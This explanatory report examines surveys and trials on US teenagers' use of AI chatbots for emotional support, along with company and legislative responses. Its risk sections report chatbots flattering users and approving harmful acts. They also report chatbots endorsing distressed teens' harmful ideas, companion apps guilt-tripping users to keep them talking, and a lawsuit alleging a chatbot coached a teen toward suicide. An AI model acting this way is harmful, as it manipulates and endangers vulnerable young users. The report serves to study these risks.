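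Pew also published nothing on how often teenagers use chatbots in these ways, what they talk about, which chatbot they choose or whether it helps. Other research covers some of these questions, though for somewhat different groups.

RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that 19.2% of 1,009 people surveyed in November 2025 had asked a chatbot for help when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed. About 43% of those users did so at least monthly. According to AJMC, only 5.8% did so daily or almost daily. Since 18- to 21-year-olds were much more likely than younger teenagers to seek this kind of help, these figures describe college-age users as much as high school students.

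Using the Aura keyboard records, Maheux and colleagues found that 12% of the young people in their sample had typed something to a chatbot at least once to get support with sadness, worry or loneliness, such as a worry about making new friends. Eight percent had done so about anger or frustration, such as a complaint about annoying parents. These subjects came up on only about 3% and 1% of the days of use, respectively. Friendly chat, such as asking a chatbot how it is doing, was more common. A quarter of the young people had tried it, which happens to match the 25% of chatbot users in Pew's survey who reported casual conversation.

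ChatGPT was a common choice for both emotional support and casual conversation. More than 250 of the 417 young people who had sought support with sadness or worry had used ChatGPT for it, as had more than 450 of the 852 who had chatted with an app as if with a friend. So a teenager's "AI companion" is often the same program that helps with schoolwork. Maheux and colleagues also found that young people who went to an app for support often used it as a tool on the same day.

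Open requests for support may have been rare because some young people cope with distress through role-play instead of asking for help. A boy who is being bullied might play a hero who defeats his enemies, and neither he nor survey researchers would call that emotional support.

### Why Black teenagers seek support more often

Emotional support shows one of the largest relative gaps between racial groups among the purposes Pew asked about. McClain and colleagues report shares of all teenagers. The shares of chatbot users in this table are those figures divided by the share of each group that uses chatbots.

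| Teenagers | Emotional support or advice, all teens | Emotional support or advice, chatbot users | Casual conversation, all teens | Casual conversation, chatbot users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 21% | about 30% | 22% | about 32% |
| Hispanic | 13% | about 19% | 18% | about 26% |
| White | 8% | about 14% | 14% | about 24% |

The 7.8-point margin of error for Black teenagers shrinks to a little over 6 points for a result of 21%, which gives a range of about 15% to 27%. The 13-point gap between Black and White teenagers is nearly twice its own margin of about 7 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The 8-point gap between Black and Hispanic teenagers only just exceeds its margin.

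More widespread chatbot use among Black teenagers can't explain the gap either, because the gap remains among teenagers who use chatbots. Black users are about 2.2 times as likely as White users to have sought emotional support, but only 1.3 times as likely to have had a casual conversation. The reason seems to have more to do with emotional support than with casual conversation.

Researchers most often cite access to care as the explanation. In RAND's survey, Black users were more likely than White users to seek mental health advice from a chatbot at least monthly. The researchers suggested that Black youth may have less access to professionals, or may feel that clinicians are less responsive to their needs. AJMC describes the Black users as "more than 5 times as likely" to seek this advice, but that is based on an odds ratio of 5.45, which exaggerates the difference when a behavior is common.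 If 40% of White users sought advice monthly, an odds ratio of 5.45 would mean that about 78% of Black users did, or about twice as many. The estimate is also very imprecise, with a 95% range of 1.44 to 20.66. Under the same assumption, that would mean between 49% and 93% of Black users.

Cost may be one reason teenagers turn to chatbots for emotional support. Word In Black's *The Algorithm May Not See You* (2026) reports that uninsured people, particularly Black Americans and young adults, are among the most likely to ask AI for health information and mental health guidance. Some of them can't afford a doctor's visit or get an appointment. But the article is about Americans in general, and a 14-year-old rarely decides whether to see a doctor.

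RAND found that young people who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health were more likely to use a chatbot for advice, which seems to count against poor access as an explanation. Poor access could still be a factor, because people who see a doctor about their mental health are also more likely to have a problem to discuss, and they may wait months between appointments. The finding does show that many young people use chatbots alongside professional care.

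Stigma, the fear that others will think less of you for needing help, could matter too. Hopelab's *Six Reasons Young People Told Us They Go to AI* (2026) draws on interviews with 30 people aged 14 to 22. A Black teenage girl asked a chatbot questions about her body because she didn't feel judged there. A young Black woman talked to ChatGPT about racial slights because her best friend, who was White, "would not understand that at all." The interviews show that some young people have these reasons, but 30 people are too few to show whether the reasons are more common among Black teenagers. Pew has published nothing on whether the teenagers it surveyed had health insurance, a therapist or a friend to talk to.

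### Why teenagers confide in a chatbot

A chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far and sometimes on details saved from earlier conversations. A teenager who tells it she had a fight with her best friend may get sympathy, a question about what happened and suggestions for what to say the next day. If she doesn't like them, she can ask for more. She can do this at any hour, and nobody at school will find out unless she tells them.

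Hopelab's interviewees often mentioned chatbots' availability. One young woman asked a chatbot at four in the morning how to manage stress and learned to calm herself by noticing things around her. Another said she goes to ChatGPT first because she doesn't want to wait two or three days for a friend to call back.

Some turned to chatbots to spare their friends. One young adult had been talking to a friend about problems with a partner, but switched to a chatbot when the friend went through a breakup. Others wanted better advice than they were getting. Before a big soccer game, one boy's father told him to focus, while a chatbot gave him specific ways to calm down, which he said worked.

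In the RAND survey, 63% of those who sought mental health advice from a chatbot had told nobody about it. The company that runs the chatbot still has access to conversations that young people hide from their parents. One young person told Hopelab that you can "just delete a ChatGPT log," but Hopelab warns that companies can suffer data breaches and have their own reasons to use what people tell them.

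Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) report in *I am here for you* that a chatbot that talks like someone in a relationship with the user appeals to adolescents, especially socially and emotionally vulnerable ones. This is a problem for designers because the warm tone that gets a lonely 13-year-old to open up to a chatbot may also make it harder for him to stop talking to it.

A researcher interviewed in the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Answers* sees the trend as "a story about access, trust, and unmet need" as well as technology. On this view, taking chatbots away from teenagers would leave that need unmet.

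### How it can go wrong

One risk is that chatbots agree too readily. Companies train them partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. A chatbot also receives only the user's account of a quarrel. According to Hopelab, a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues found that chatbots were more likely than people to approve of harmful, unethical or illegal things users had done. People who discussed personal problems with an overly agreeable chatbot became less willing to apologize or take responsibility. For a teenager who has just fallen out with a friend, that could end the friendship.

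Some teenagers notice that AI tends to agree with them. A Black teenage girl told the interviewers that it "agrees with whatever you want to hear," and asked why anyone would then talk to a person who might disagree.

Agreement is most dangerous when a teenager is in crisis. Hopelab cites a 2025 study by Clark that presented chatbots with harmful ideas from distressed teenagers. Every chatbot endorsed at least one of the ideas. That is a poor result for programs that may be talking to thousands of such teenagers, although a single endorsement was enough to count against a chatbot. Companies have replaced many of their models since then, so the 2025 results are weak evidence of how good today's chatbots are.

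Chatbots can also cause problems outside of a crisis. *Setting Boundaries for AI Companions* (Gallagher, 2026) summarizes Hinduja and Patchin's survey of 3,466 young Americans, in which 47% of the 13- to 17-year-olds who used conversational AI reported at least one harm. The 47% covers a broad range of harms, including the 32% who said a chatbot had asked them for personal information that made them uncomfortable, which is unpleasant but very different from being encouraged to do something dangerous.

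*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, a 2026 review of research on companion apps, describes an audit of six major ones. When users said goodbye, five of the apps responded with emotional manipulation, such as making them feel guilty, which kept people in the conversation longer. The participants came from the general population, but there is little reason to think teenagers would find the manipulation easier to resist.

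The slowest risk to develop is that chatbots take the place of people. In ASU News' *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* (2026), the researcher Ha argues that teenagers need emotional moments with friends, partners and family as "building blocks" for learning how to handle relationships. Maheux and colleagues add that simulated relationships could teach young people to expect relationships without conflict or a duty to care for the other person. Neither group measured whether these effects occur.

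*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analyzed 3,930 Reddit posts relevant to teenagers' use of companion chatbots. The posts described comfort, recognition and a chance to practice relationships, but also dependence, withdrawal from other people and trouble at school. Users felt guilt and grief over their chatbots even though they knew the chatbots were artificial. People with dramatic stories are more likely to post on Reddit, so the study shows what kinds of harm and benefit occur but not how common they are.

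One young adult Hopelab interviewed had become so used to chatbots' instant replies that they got irritated with friends who answered slowly. Others used chatbots to get closer to people, for instance by asking how to begin a difficult conversation.

### Which comes first, the distress or the chatbot

Several large surveys have found that young people who use chatbots for emotional support are doing worse than their peers. A University of Ottawa study covered 39,761 Ontario students in grades 4 through 12. One in five had used AI for emotional support or personal advice, and these students were significantly more likely to have serious emotional problems, to feel isolated and to doubt that they mattered to others.

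A link like this would appear even if chatbots helped everyone who used them, because students who are never upset have no reason to ask for comfort. People who take painkillers likewise report more pain than people who don't. The JED Foundation, a mental health nonprofit, found a similar link in a survey of students, including more past suicidal thoughts among those who used AI when distressed. Its head of research, Kayla Anderson, said in NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) that the data can't show whether AI use contributes to poor mental health or whether distressed students turn to AI.

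Anne Maheux, the University of North Carolina psychologist who led the Aura study, told NPR that preliminary data suggest young people with worse mental health seek out AI, and that using it may then make their problems worse. The Aura study can't test this because it recorded what young people typed, not how they were doing.

Following the same people over time is a better way to study how chatbot use relates to well-being. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to keep doing so. Those who used them more heavily at the second survey had lower well-being, even after the researchers accounted for well-being at the first. The heavier users also spent less time with other people in person, which seemed to explain most of the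 link.

The effect was small. Someone whose use was one standard deviation above average spent about 0.17 standard deviations less time with people, which was associated with about 0.02 standard deviations lower well-being. That would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 49th. Heavy use at the start did not directly predict lower well-being a year later.

Even a year of follow-up doesn't show which came first. Zhang and colleagues measured time with other people and final well-being in the same survey, so a user who had lost friends for some other reason could have become unhappy and turned to a chatbot. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, a review of research on dependence on conversational AI, warns that a statistical model can't establish the order of events measured at the same time. Nearly two-thirds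 of the original participants were also missing from the second survey. The study covered Character.AI users in general, so its results may not apply to a 15-year-old who occasionally asks ChatGPT for advice.

### What trials have found

Randomized trials, which can separate cause from correlation, have had more favorable results than the surveys, but they have mostly tested different chatbots.

Feng, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, reviewed 31 trials with adolescents and young adults (ages 15 to 39). Across the 21 trials that measured distress, people who used a chatbot ended up 0.35 standard deviations less distressed than the comparison groups, which means the average chatbot user was less distressed than about 64% of people in those groups. Depression, anxiety and stress all fell, but positive feelings did not increase.

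Unlike ChatGPT, these chatbots were designed to improve health, usually with exercises from cognitive behavioral therapy, a treatment that teaches people to question unhelpful thoughts. Most followed fixed rules or picked replies from a prepared set. Only three trials tested chatbots that wrote their own replies, and the result for depression was too uncertain to show whether those chatbots worked. In 18 of the 31 trials, the chatbot came with safety measures such as a crisis hotline or access to a professional.

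Chatbots did better than a waiting list or reading material, but Feng and colleagues found no significant advantage over active alternatives such as a patient's usual treatment. More than half of the trials lost over a fifth of their chatbot group before the end.

Another review, *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots*, found a similar benefit for depression (0.40 standard deviations in ten trials) but almost none for anxiety (eight trials). The benefit for depression is therefore better established than the benefit for anxiety.

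A newer trial tested a more modern system on 995 distressed university students aged 18 to 35. According to ReachMD, the researchers randomly assigned them to 12 weeks with a conversational AI, in-person group therapy or a waiting list. Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* reports that the researchers saw a positive role for such systems, but mainly as "an adjunct or early intervention tool," used alongside treatment or before problems become severe.

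Ordinary companionship with chatbots has shown less benefit and less harm. The review of companion apps describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships with other people. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. Three weeks may be too short for a chatbot to displace friends, but the result is a reason to doubt that companions are addictive for most people who try them.

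None of these trials tested unsupervised use of a general chatbot such as ChatGPT for comfort or advice, which is probably what many of the 2.6 million teenagers do. Trials with young people in serious distress are also hard to carry out. *Challenges in Implementing a Mobile AI Chatbot Intervention for Depression Among Youth* (Fujita, Yano and colleagues, 2025) reports on a trial in Japan that ended early. It was meant for young people waiting for psychiatric care, whom a chatbot might help or harm the most.

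Teenagers' own ratings do little to fill this gap. In the RAND survey, 92% of those who had sought mental health advice from a chatbot called it somewhat or very helpful, but the researchers caution that this may reflect flattery rather than good advice. Average ratings could also be high even if chatbots seriously harmed a few teenagers. If one in 10,000 of the teenagers who turn to chatbots for support were seriously harmed, about 260 would be affected, but a trial with a few hundred participants would almost certainly miss the harm.

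For most teenagers, the evidence is consistent with either a small benefit or a small harm. The evidence is weakest for teenagers already in crisis, whose cases companies and lawmakers have responded to.

### What companies and lawmakers have done

Most of the changes below came during or after Pew's survey, which ended on October 9, 2025. The 12% and 16% figures therefore describe teenagers who used chatbots under looser rules.

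Quartz reported that OpenAI promised parental controls for ChatGPT after the parents of a teenager who died by suicide sued the company, alleging that the chatbot had coached him. OpenAI released the controls on September 29, 2025, four days into Pew's survey. Once a parent and a teenager link their accounts, the parent can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable or turn off features such as memory and voice. Parents can't read the conversations, but OpenAI may alert them if it detects signs of serious distress. The controls work only if the teenager agrees to link accounts, which is a drawback because most young people who seek mental health advice from chatbots don't tell anyone.

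In January 2026 OpenAI began rolling out age prediction, which doesn't rely on parents. The system estimates whether a user is under 18 from signs such as the account's age and the times of day it is active, and applies stricter content settings if so. Adults can prove their age if the system mistakes them for teenagers, but teenagers have little reason to correct the opposite mistake.

Character.AI went further, announcing in October 2025 that users under 18 would lose access to open-ended conversations with its characters by November 25 and that it would check ages more strictly. They could still use other features, such as making stories and videos. Pew found that 9% of teenagers, or about 1.9 million people, use Character.AI, but it surveyed them just before this change, so the figure should not be treated as current. The ban did not cover similar conversations in ChatGPT or smaller role-play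 apps.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, on October 13, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires companies to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to crisis services. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must tell the user that the chatbot is AI, remind them to take a break at least every three hours, and take steps to prevent sexually explicit content. People harmed by a violation can sue. The law covers systems that can meet a user's social needs, which may include general assistants as well as character apps. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept minors from using many companion chatbots.

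The word "knows" weakens the protections for minors, because a company has fewer duties toward a user whose age it never learns. Age prediction could close some of this gap, but only if it works well on teenagers who want to pass as adults.

In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Snap and the maker of Character.AI, to explain how they test and limit the effects of companion chatbots on children. The order set no new rules. Quartz reported that senators also called for an investigation of Meta after an internal document reportedly allowed its chatbot to have romantic conversations with children. In October 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to verify users' ages.

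In August 2026, Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), which advises the state legislature, published *AI Chatbots*, a report on companionship and minors with recommendations on emotional and relational harms. It supplemented a study of chatbots that the commission had completed the year before.

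## Why other surveys of young people give different figures

Pew found that 12% of teenagers had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice. In October 2026, NPR reported on a survey of about 5,500 students by the Jed Foundation, a mental health nonprofit. Nearly two-thirds of them used chatbots as companions or when they were stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed. The share of young people who use chatbots at all also varies between surveys, from 64% of teenagers in Pew's to 77% of teenagers in a screen-time survey by Common Sense Media (2026) and 90% of students in the Jed Foundation's.

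Pew and the Jed Foundation surveyed different groups and asked different questions, so the fivefold difference between their figures, collected about a year apart, can't be read as growth in the share of young people turning to chatbots for comfort.

Four other surveys give different figures partly because they covered different uses or kinds of AI. McBain, Bozick and colleagues (2025) asked about help with difficult feelings in *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (JAMA Network Open), and RAND did a similar survey in November 2025. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) covered companions, and its *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) covered AI of every kind, from chatbots to search summaries.

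| Survey | When | Ages | People | Where they came from | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McBain and colleagues | Feb.–March 2025 | 12–21 | 1,058 | Two probability panels | Seeking advice or help from generative AI when "sad, angry, or nervous" | 13.1% |
| Common Sense Media, companions | April–May 2025 | 13–17 | 1,060 | Probability panel and volunteers | Having used AI companions, defined as "digital friends or characters" | Nearly 3 in 4 |
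| McClain and colleagues (Pew) | Sept.–Oct. 2025 | 13–17 | 1,458 | Probability panel, through parents | Whether they "ever use" a chatbot; having used one to "get emotional support or advice" | 64%; 12% |
| RAND | Nov. 2025 | 12–21 | 1,009 | RAND's youth panel | Using chatbots for advice or help when "sad, angry, nervous or stressed" | 19.2% |
| The Jed Foundation (2026) | Oct. 2025–April 2026 | Middle and high school | Over 5,500 | 21 schools and districts in its programs | Using a chatbot; using one as a companion or when stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed | 90%; nearly two-thirds |
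| Common Sense Media, AI use | March 2026 | 9–17 | 1,204 | Probability panel, through parents | Having "ever used" a chatbot; how often they use AI for "discussing your feelings or personal problems" | 67%; 37% of AI users |
| Common Sense Media, screen time | Published Oct. 2026 | 9–17 | 1,211 | Nationally representative sample | Having used AI, such as chatbots and companions, in their free time | 65%; 77% of teens |

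The Jed Foundation's row is based on published descriptions of its survey rather than the questionnaire, and those descriptions vary. In preliminary results from July 2026, the foundation said that 4 in 5 students used "some type of AI" and nearly 3 in 5 used it when they felt sad, stressed or lonely. *New JED Research Shows Link Between Teens' AI Use, Suicidal Thoughts* (2026), the foundation's October press release, gives the figure for difficult feelings as "more than half". NPR's figure of nearly two-thirds also includes companionship, which may be why it is higher. All of these figures are more than four times Pew's 12%.

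### Growth and age

The Jed Foundation began collecting answers in October 2025, the month Pew finished, and stopped in April 2026. Chatbot use therefore had little time to grow between the two surveys, even though their publication dates suggest a gap of a year.

In RAND's two surveys, the share seeking help with difficult feelings rose from 13.1% in February and March 2025 to 19.2% in November, or by nearly half in about nine months. At roughly that pace, Pew's 12% would have reached about 15% by March 2026. Even that may be too high, because some of the rise in RAND's figures may reflect changes in the survey's wording. The November survey added "stressed" to the list of feelings and added Character.AI and Meta AI to the chatbots named as examples.

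Age matters more in RAND's surveys than in the others. McBain and colleagues found that 22.2% of 18- to 21-year-olds had sought this kind of help, and that age group made up 37% of the weighted sample. Taking them out leaves:

(13.1 − 0.37 × 22.2) ÷ 0.63 ≈ 7.8

So only about 8% of 12- to 17-year-olds had done so in early 2025. If use then grew at the same rate in both age groups, the share of 12- to 17-year-olds would have been about 11% in November, close to the 12% Pew found a month earlier. The similarity is partly luck, since the questions differ and the calculation assumes equal growth. But RAND's 19.2% is no reason to think Pew's figure is too low.

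Age makes the gap between the figures for general chatbot use harder to explain. Younger children use chatbots less, so including them should have lowered the Jed Foundation's figure of 90%. NPR gives the students' ages as 9 to 17, but few 9-year-olds attend middle school, so most of the students were probably at least 11.

The screen-time survey's figure for teenagers, 77%, is the one to compare with Pew's 64%. The survey's overall figure of 65% includes 9- to 12-year-olds, so its similarity to Pew's figure is not evidence that chatbot use had stopped growing.

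### Schools and volunteers

The Jed Foundation surveyed students from schools and districts enrolled in its programs, which help schools support students' mental health and prevent suicide. Schools that sign up may be more worried about their students than other schools are, or may talk with them more about their feelings. The large sample does not correct for any such differences.

Students may also answer more openly in a school survey than at home, where a parent has just agreed to let them take part. Even if this doubled the share who say they seek emotional support from chatbots, Pew's figure would rise only from 12% to 24%.

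These students' other answers suggest that they were not very unusual. According to the Jed Foundation's July release, more than half used AI for academics, while 54% of Pew's teenagers had used chatbots for schoolwork. More than one in ten talked to AI for companionship, close to the 16% in Pew's survey who had used a chatbot for casual conversation. If the choice of schools explained the gap in emotional use, the Jed Foundation's figures for academics and companionship would probably be much higher than Pew's as well.

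Volunteers could have affected only one survey in the table, the 2025 survey of companions. EMARKETER's *One-Third of Teens Use AI Companions for Social or Relational Purposes* (2025) says that 719 of the teenagers came from a probability panel and 341 from an opt-in panel, where some people say yes to almost everything. But even if all 341 volunteers said they had used an AI companion, about 60% of the others must have said so too for the total to reach nearly three in four (ignoring weights). The volunteers may have raised the result somewhat, but most of it must have another cause.

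### A purpose or a mood

Pew asked what teenagers had used chatbots for, while the Jed Foundation's main figure describes how students felt when they used AI. Students can use AI while stressed or lonely without seeking emotional support from it, for example by asking ChatGPT to outline an essay they are stressed about.

Most students are stressed at some point in a school year, and many use AI regularly, so many have probably used it while stressed. The Jed Foundation's figure therefore covers people seeking comfort, people looking for a distraction and people doing homework under pressure.

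Another Jed Foundation survey, conducted with Surgo Health, shows how much the wording of the question matters. *AI Can Be a Bridge to Care* reports that 12% of the more than 1,300 respondents, aged 13 to 24, said they used generative AI for their mental health. That is the same as Pew's figure, though for an older group. A teenager who complains to ChatGPT about her brother may not think of that as using AI for her mental health.

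Common Sense Media's March 2026 survey is a better comparison with Pew because it also reached young people through parents on a probability panel and reported results by age. Among those who use AI, 39% of 13- to 15-year-olds and 48% of 16- and 17-year-olds had used it to discuss feelings or personal problems. This works out to about 38% of all teenagers, including those who don't use AI.

The 38% is 26 points higher than Pew's figure for teenagers of the same ages less than six months earlier. At RAND's pace, growth would account for about 3 of those points. The remaining 23 are far more than chance would produce, and most of them probably come from the questions:

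- "Personal problems" can include a quarrel with a friend or a bad haircut, which few people would describe as a need for emotional support.
- Common Sense Media asked about AI of every kind, so reading an AI summary after searching for "why does my friend ignore me" might count.
- It asked how often young people did this, with answers ranging from "almost constantly" to "never," while Pew asked for a yes or no. People who had done it once or twice could choose "less than once a month," and 14% of AI users did.

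In the same survey, Common Sense Media asked young people whom they would go to first about their feelings or personal problems. Only 5% chose a chatbot, while 56% chose a trusted adult and 32% a friend. Many who have told a chatbot about a problem would still rather talk to a person.

The broad definition of AI could also explain the Jed Foundation's 90%. Its July release refers to "some type of AI," although NPR describes the same measure as chatbot use. In Common Sense Media's March survey, 86% of 9- to 17-year-olds had used AI of some kind, but only 67% had used a chatbot. Search summaries were the most common type, used by 75%. If the Jed Foundation's students were also counting such tools, their 90% would be in line with Common Sense Media's 86%.

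### What counts as a companion

In spring 2025, nearly three in four teenagers told Common Sense Media that they had used AI companions. A few months later, Pew found that only 64% used any chatbot. Since companions are a kind of chatbot, both figures can be right only if the two surveys defined their terms differently.

*Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), the full report on companions, names CHAI, Character.AI, Nomi and Replika as examples. Only Character.AI is on Pew's list, and 9% of teenagers used it. Even if the other three together were several times as popular as Character.AI, the total would not be close to three in four.

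According to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025), the survey defined companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want," which could include general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A teenager who has only asked ChatGPT about fractions might still say yes when asked if she has used a companion, because she can text it whenever she wants.

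According to Education Week (2025), Michael Robb, one of the report's authors, wondered whether some teenagers had confused companions with general chatbots, even though the question defined the term. He added that it was "likely still a lot of kids."

The same survey also found that one-third of teenagers used companions for social or relational purposes, according to EMARKETER. In Pew's survey, between 16% and 28% had used a chatbot for casual conversation, emotional support or both. These figures still differ, but they are much closer than three in four and 12%.

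### A student worried about a chemistry test

Surveys differ in what they count as turning to AI for emotional support. For example, a 15-year-old in Texas told NPR that he was so afraid of failing an early chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT, "Will I be OK? Will my GPA still be fine?" Some surveys would count this as emotional support, and others would not.

| Question | Would he say yes? |
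|---|---|
| The Jed Foundation: used AI when stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed | Yes |
| RAND, November 2025: advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | Yes |
| RAND, early 2025: advice or help when sad, angry or nervous | Yes, if he calls his fear nervousness |
| Common Sense Media, March 2026: discussing feelings or personal problems | Probably |
| Pew: emotional support or advice | Perhaps |
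| Common Sense Media, 2025: used digital friends or characters | Only if he thinks of ChatGPT that way |
| Pew: casual conversation | Probably not |
| The Jed Foundation and Surgo Health: used AI for mental health | Probably not |

The teenager's answer to Pew's question is the hardest to predict. He wanted reassurance, which is a form of emotional support, but he might think he was asking about school and report it only under schoolwork or searching for information.

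Suppose a stressed student asks a chatbot for ten practice problems. The Jed Foundation's survey would count this as emotional use because he used AI while stressed. RAND's might too, because practice problems are a kind of help and he was nervous when he asked for them. Pew's would count it only as schoolwork. If a calm classmate asked what score she needed on the final to keep a B, probably none of the surveys would count it as emotional use.

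Most of the difference between 12% and nearly two-thirds probably comes from cases like his. Young people in serious distress should answer yes to nearly all of these questions, so they raise every survey's figure. The broad questions also cover everyday worries, which are much more common.

### Which figures can be compared

RAND's two surveys are the best available evidence that emotional use has grown, although the changes in wording may have exaggerated the growth. Pew's 12% is only roughly comparable with RAND's results, even after adjustment for age. Common Sense Media's two 2026 surveys are comparable with each other on teenagers' chatbot use, and with Pew's 64% if one allows for the different questions.

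The differences between the Jed Foundation's figures and Pew's (nearly two-thirds versus 12%, and 90% versus 64%) are not evidence of growth. The 2025 figure for companions can't be used to estimate how many teenagers use chatbots or how many treat one as a friend.

The best estimate for late 2026 is that about three in four American teenagers, or roughly 16 million people, have used a chatbot. Common Sense Media's March survey found 71% at ages 13 to 15 and 77% at 16 and 17, which averages to about 73% for ages 13 to 17. Its October report gives 77%, although the Youth AI Safety Institute's summary also gives "nearly three-quarters." Given sampling error, any figure from 70% to 80% is plausible.

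This is higher than Pew's 64%, but the difference may not all be due to growth in chatbot use. "Have you ever used" includes teenagers who have given chatbots up, while Pew's present-tense question may not. The October survey's focus on free time may lower its figure by leaving out teenagers who use chatbots only for school.

### How often, and with how much pleasure

The share of teenagers who use chatbots regularly has changed less than the share who use them at all. In fall 2025, 28% of teenagers told Pew that they used chatbots daily. In March 2026, 29% told Common Sense Media that they used AI daily, a figure that includes search summaries and every other kind of AI. If both surveys are accurate, daily chatbot use can hardly have grown over the winter, and most of the additional users use chatbots only occasionally.

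The October figures for weekly use suggest the same thing. The Youth AI Safety Institute reports that 47% of teenagers and 26% of 9- to 12-year-olds use AI in their free time at least once a week. Pew had found that 46% of teenagers used chatbots at least several times a week, for any purpose. The October figure includes teenagers who use AI only once a week but covers only free time, so the two results don't rule out some growth.

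Only 11% of teenagers who have used AI say they enjoy it "a lot," compared with 15% of 9- to 12-year-old users. AI had the widest gap of any screen media in the survey between the share of people who use it and the share who greatly enjoy it. Asked to name the one platform they couldn't live without, 4% of the young people chose ChatGPT, while 32% of teenagers chose YouTube.

Supreet Mann, Common Sense Media's research director, suggests that young people may see AI as a tool, like a search engine or a word processor, which people don't expect to love. They may also have mixed feelings about using it. The first explanation fits Pew's finding that the most common uses are searching for information and doing schoolwork. But 89% of young AI users in Common Sense Media's March survey had used AI for fun, and many of them apparently found it only moderately entertaining.

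## What parents know, and what they accept

Pew asked each parent, "As far as you know, does your teen ever use" an AI chatbot, and named the same three examples as in the teenagers' question. About half (51%) said yes, 18% said no and 28% were not sure. The other 4% had never heard of chatbots, so they did not get the question. (Rounding brings the total to 101%.)

Among teenagers, 64% said they use chatbots, which is 13 points higher than the share of parents who said their teenager uses them. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large. The margin of error for the difference would be about 4.7 points for two unrelated samples of this size, and it is probably smaller because the parents and teenagers come from the same families.

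*What parents say about their teen’s AI use* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) describes a gap between parents' perceptions and "what teens are actually doing." But Pew relied on parents' and teenagers' answers rather than observing what teenagers do, and either answer can be wrong about a particular teenager. A boy may deny using a chatbot that his father has watched him use, or a mother may count her daughter's use of AI search summaries as chatbot use.

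### Do parents underestimate chatbot use?

The 13-point gap between the share of teenagers who use chatbots (64%) and the share of parents who say their teenager does (51%) comes largely from parents who don't know. If it came mainly from parents who wrongly believe their teenagers don't use chatbots, more parents should have said no than the 36% of teenagers who don't use them, but only 18% did. Of the parents who gave a definite answer, 74% said yes (51 ÷ 69), which is higher than the teenagers' 64%.

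The comparison between parents and teenagers also depends on the answer options. Teenagers could say only yes or no, while parents could also say they were not sure. Without that option, the parents' total could have been higher even though they knew no more. It would have been 65%, almost the same as the teenagers', if half of the unsure parents had guessed yes, and about 72% if they had split the way the other parents did. In the second case, news stories might have said that parents overestimate chatbot use.

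### What the totals leave open

In 100 families that match Pew's results, 64 teenagers would use chatbots and 51 parents would say their teenager does, but the totals don't show how many families are in both groups. The table divides the 64 teenagers by what their parents might have said. It counts parents who had not heard of chatbots as not knowing.

| Assumption | Parent says yes | Parent says no | Parent doesn't know | Share of the 64 whose parent did not say yes |
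|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every yes and no is right | 51 | 0 | 13 | 20% |
| Parents are only guessing | 33 | 11 | 20 | About half |
| Parents are wrong as often as the totals allow | 15 | 18 | 31 | 77% |

All three rows fit the published figures. In the first, no parent is wrong, and about four in ten of the parents who don't know have a teenager who uses chatbots. In the last, every parent of a teenager who doesn't use chatbots thinks the teenager does, which is hard to believe. Parents surely do better than guessing, so the true share is probably between a fifth and a half.

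Pew has both answers from every family, so it could replace this range with a single figure, but McClain and colleagues did not publish how parents' answers compared with their own teenagers'. Pew also weighted parents and teenagers separately, so the 64% and the 51% describe slightly different sets of families, and the limits of 20% and 77% are approximate.

### A survey that matched the pairs

*The Dawn of the AI Era* (Madden, Calvin and colleagues, 2024), a report for Common Sense Media, does compare parents' answers with those of their own children. Ipsos surveyed 1,045 pairs of parents and teenagers aged 13 to 18 in spring 2024, and 763 of the teenagers had used some kind of generative AI. Of those teenagers' parents, 37% said their child had used it, 39% were not sure and 23% wrongly said their child had not. Again, more parents were unsure than wrong.

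Some of the mismatch came from asking teenagers and parents different questions. Teenagers counted as users if they had tried any of several tools, including search engines with AI-generated results, which 56% had used. Parents got one question about "generative AI," a term many people would not connect with an ordinary web search. Pew's comparison is fairer because it asked both groups about chatbots and gave them the same examples.

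Parents probably know more about their teenagers' AI use than they did in 2024. If the parents in Pew's survey did at least as well as guessing, at least 51% of those whose teenagers use chatbots said so, up from 37% of the parents of AI users in the earlier survey. Pew's question was simpler, which may explain part of the increase.

Parents may miss their teenagers' AI use partly because they use AI less themselves. A parent who rarely uses ChatGPT may not recognize it on a teenager's screen. In another survey, Common Sense Media (2026) found that more than two-thirds of 12- to 17-year-olds use AI regularly, compared with under half of parents. *Emotional Intelligence and Adolescents’ Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a study of parents and adolescents, found that about 32% of the adolescents and 17% of the parents often used AI for school or work.

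Parents may also never see the screen when their children use AI. In Common Sense Media's March 2026 survey of 9- to 17-year-olds, 83% of AI users aged 13 to 15 and 94% of those aged 16 and 17 used AI on their own phone, computer or tablet. One young person, asked what adults may not know about AI, wrote, "They don't know that I use it in school often."

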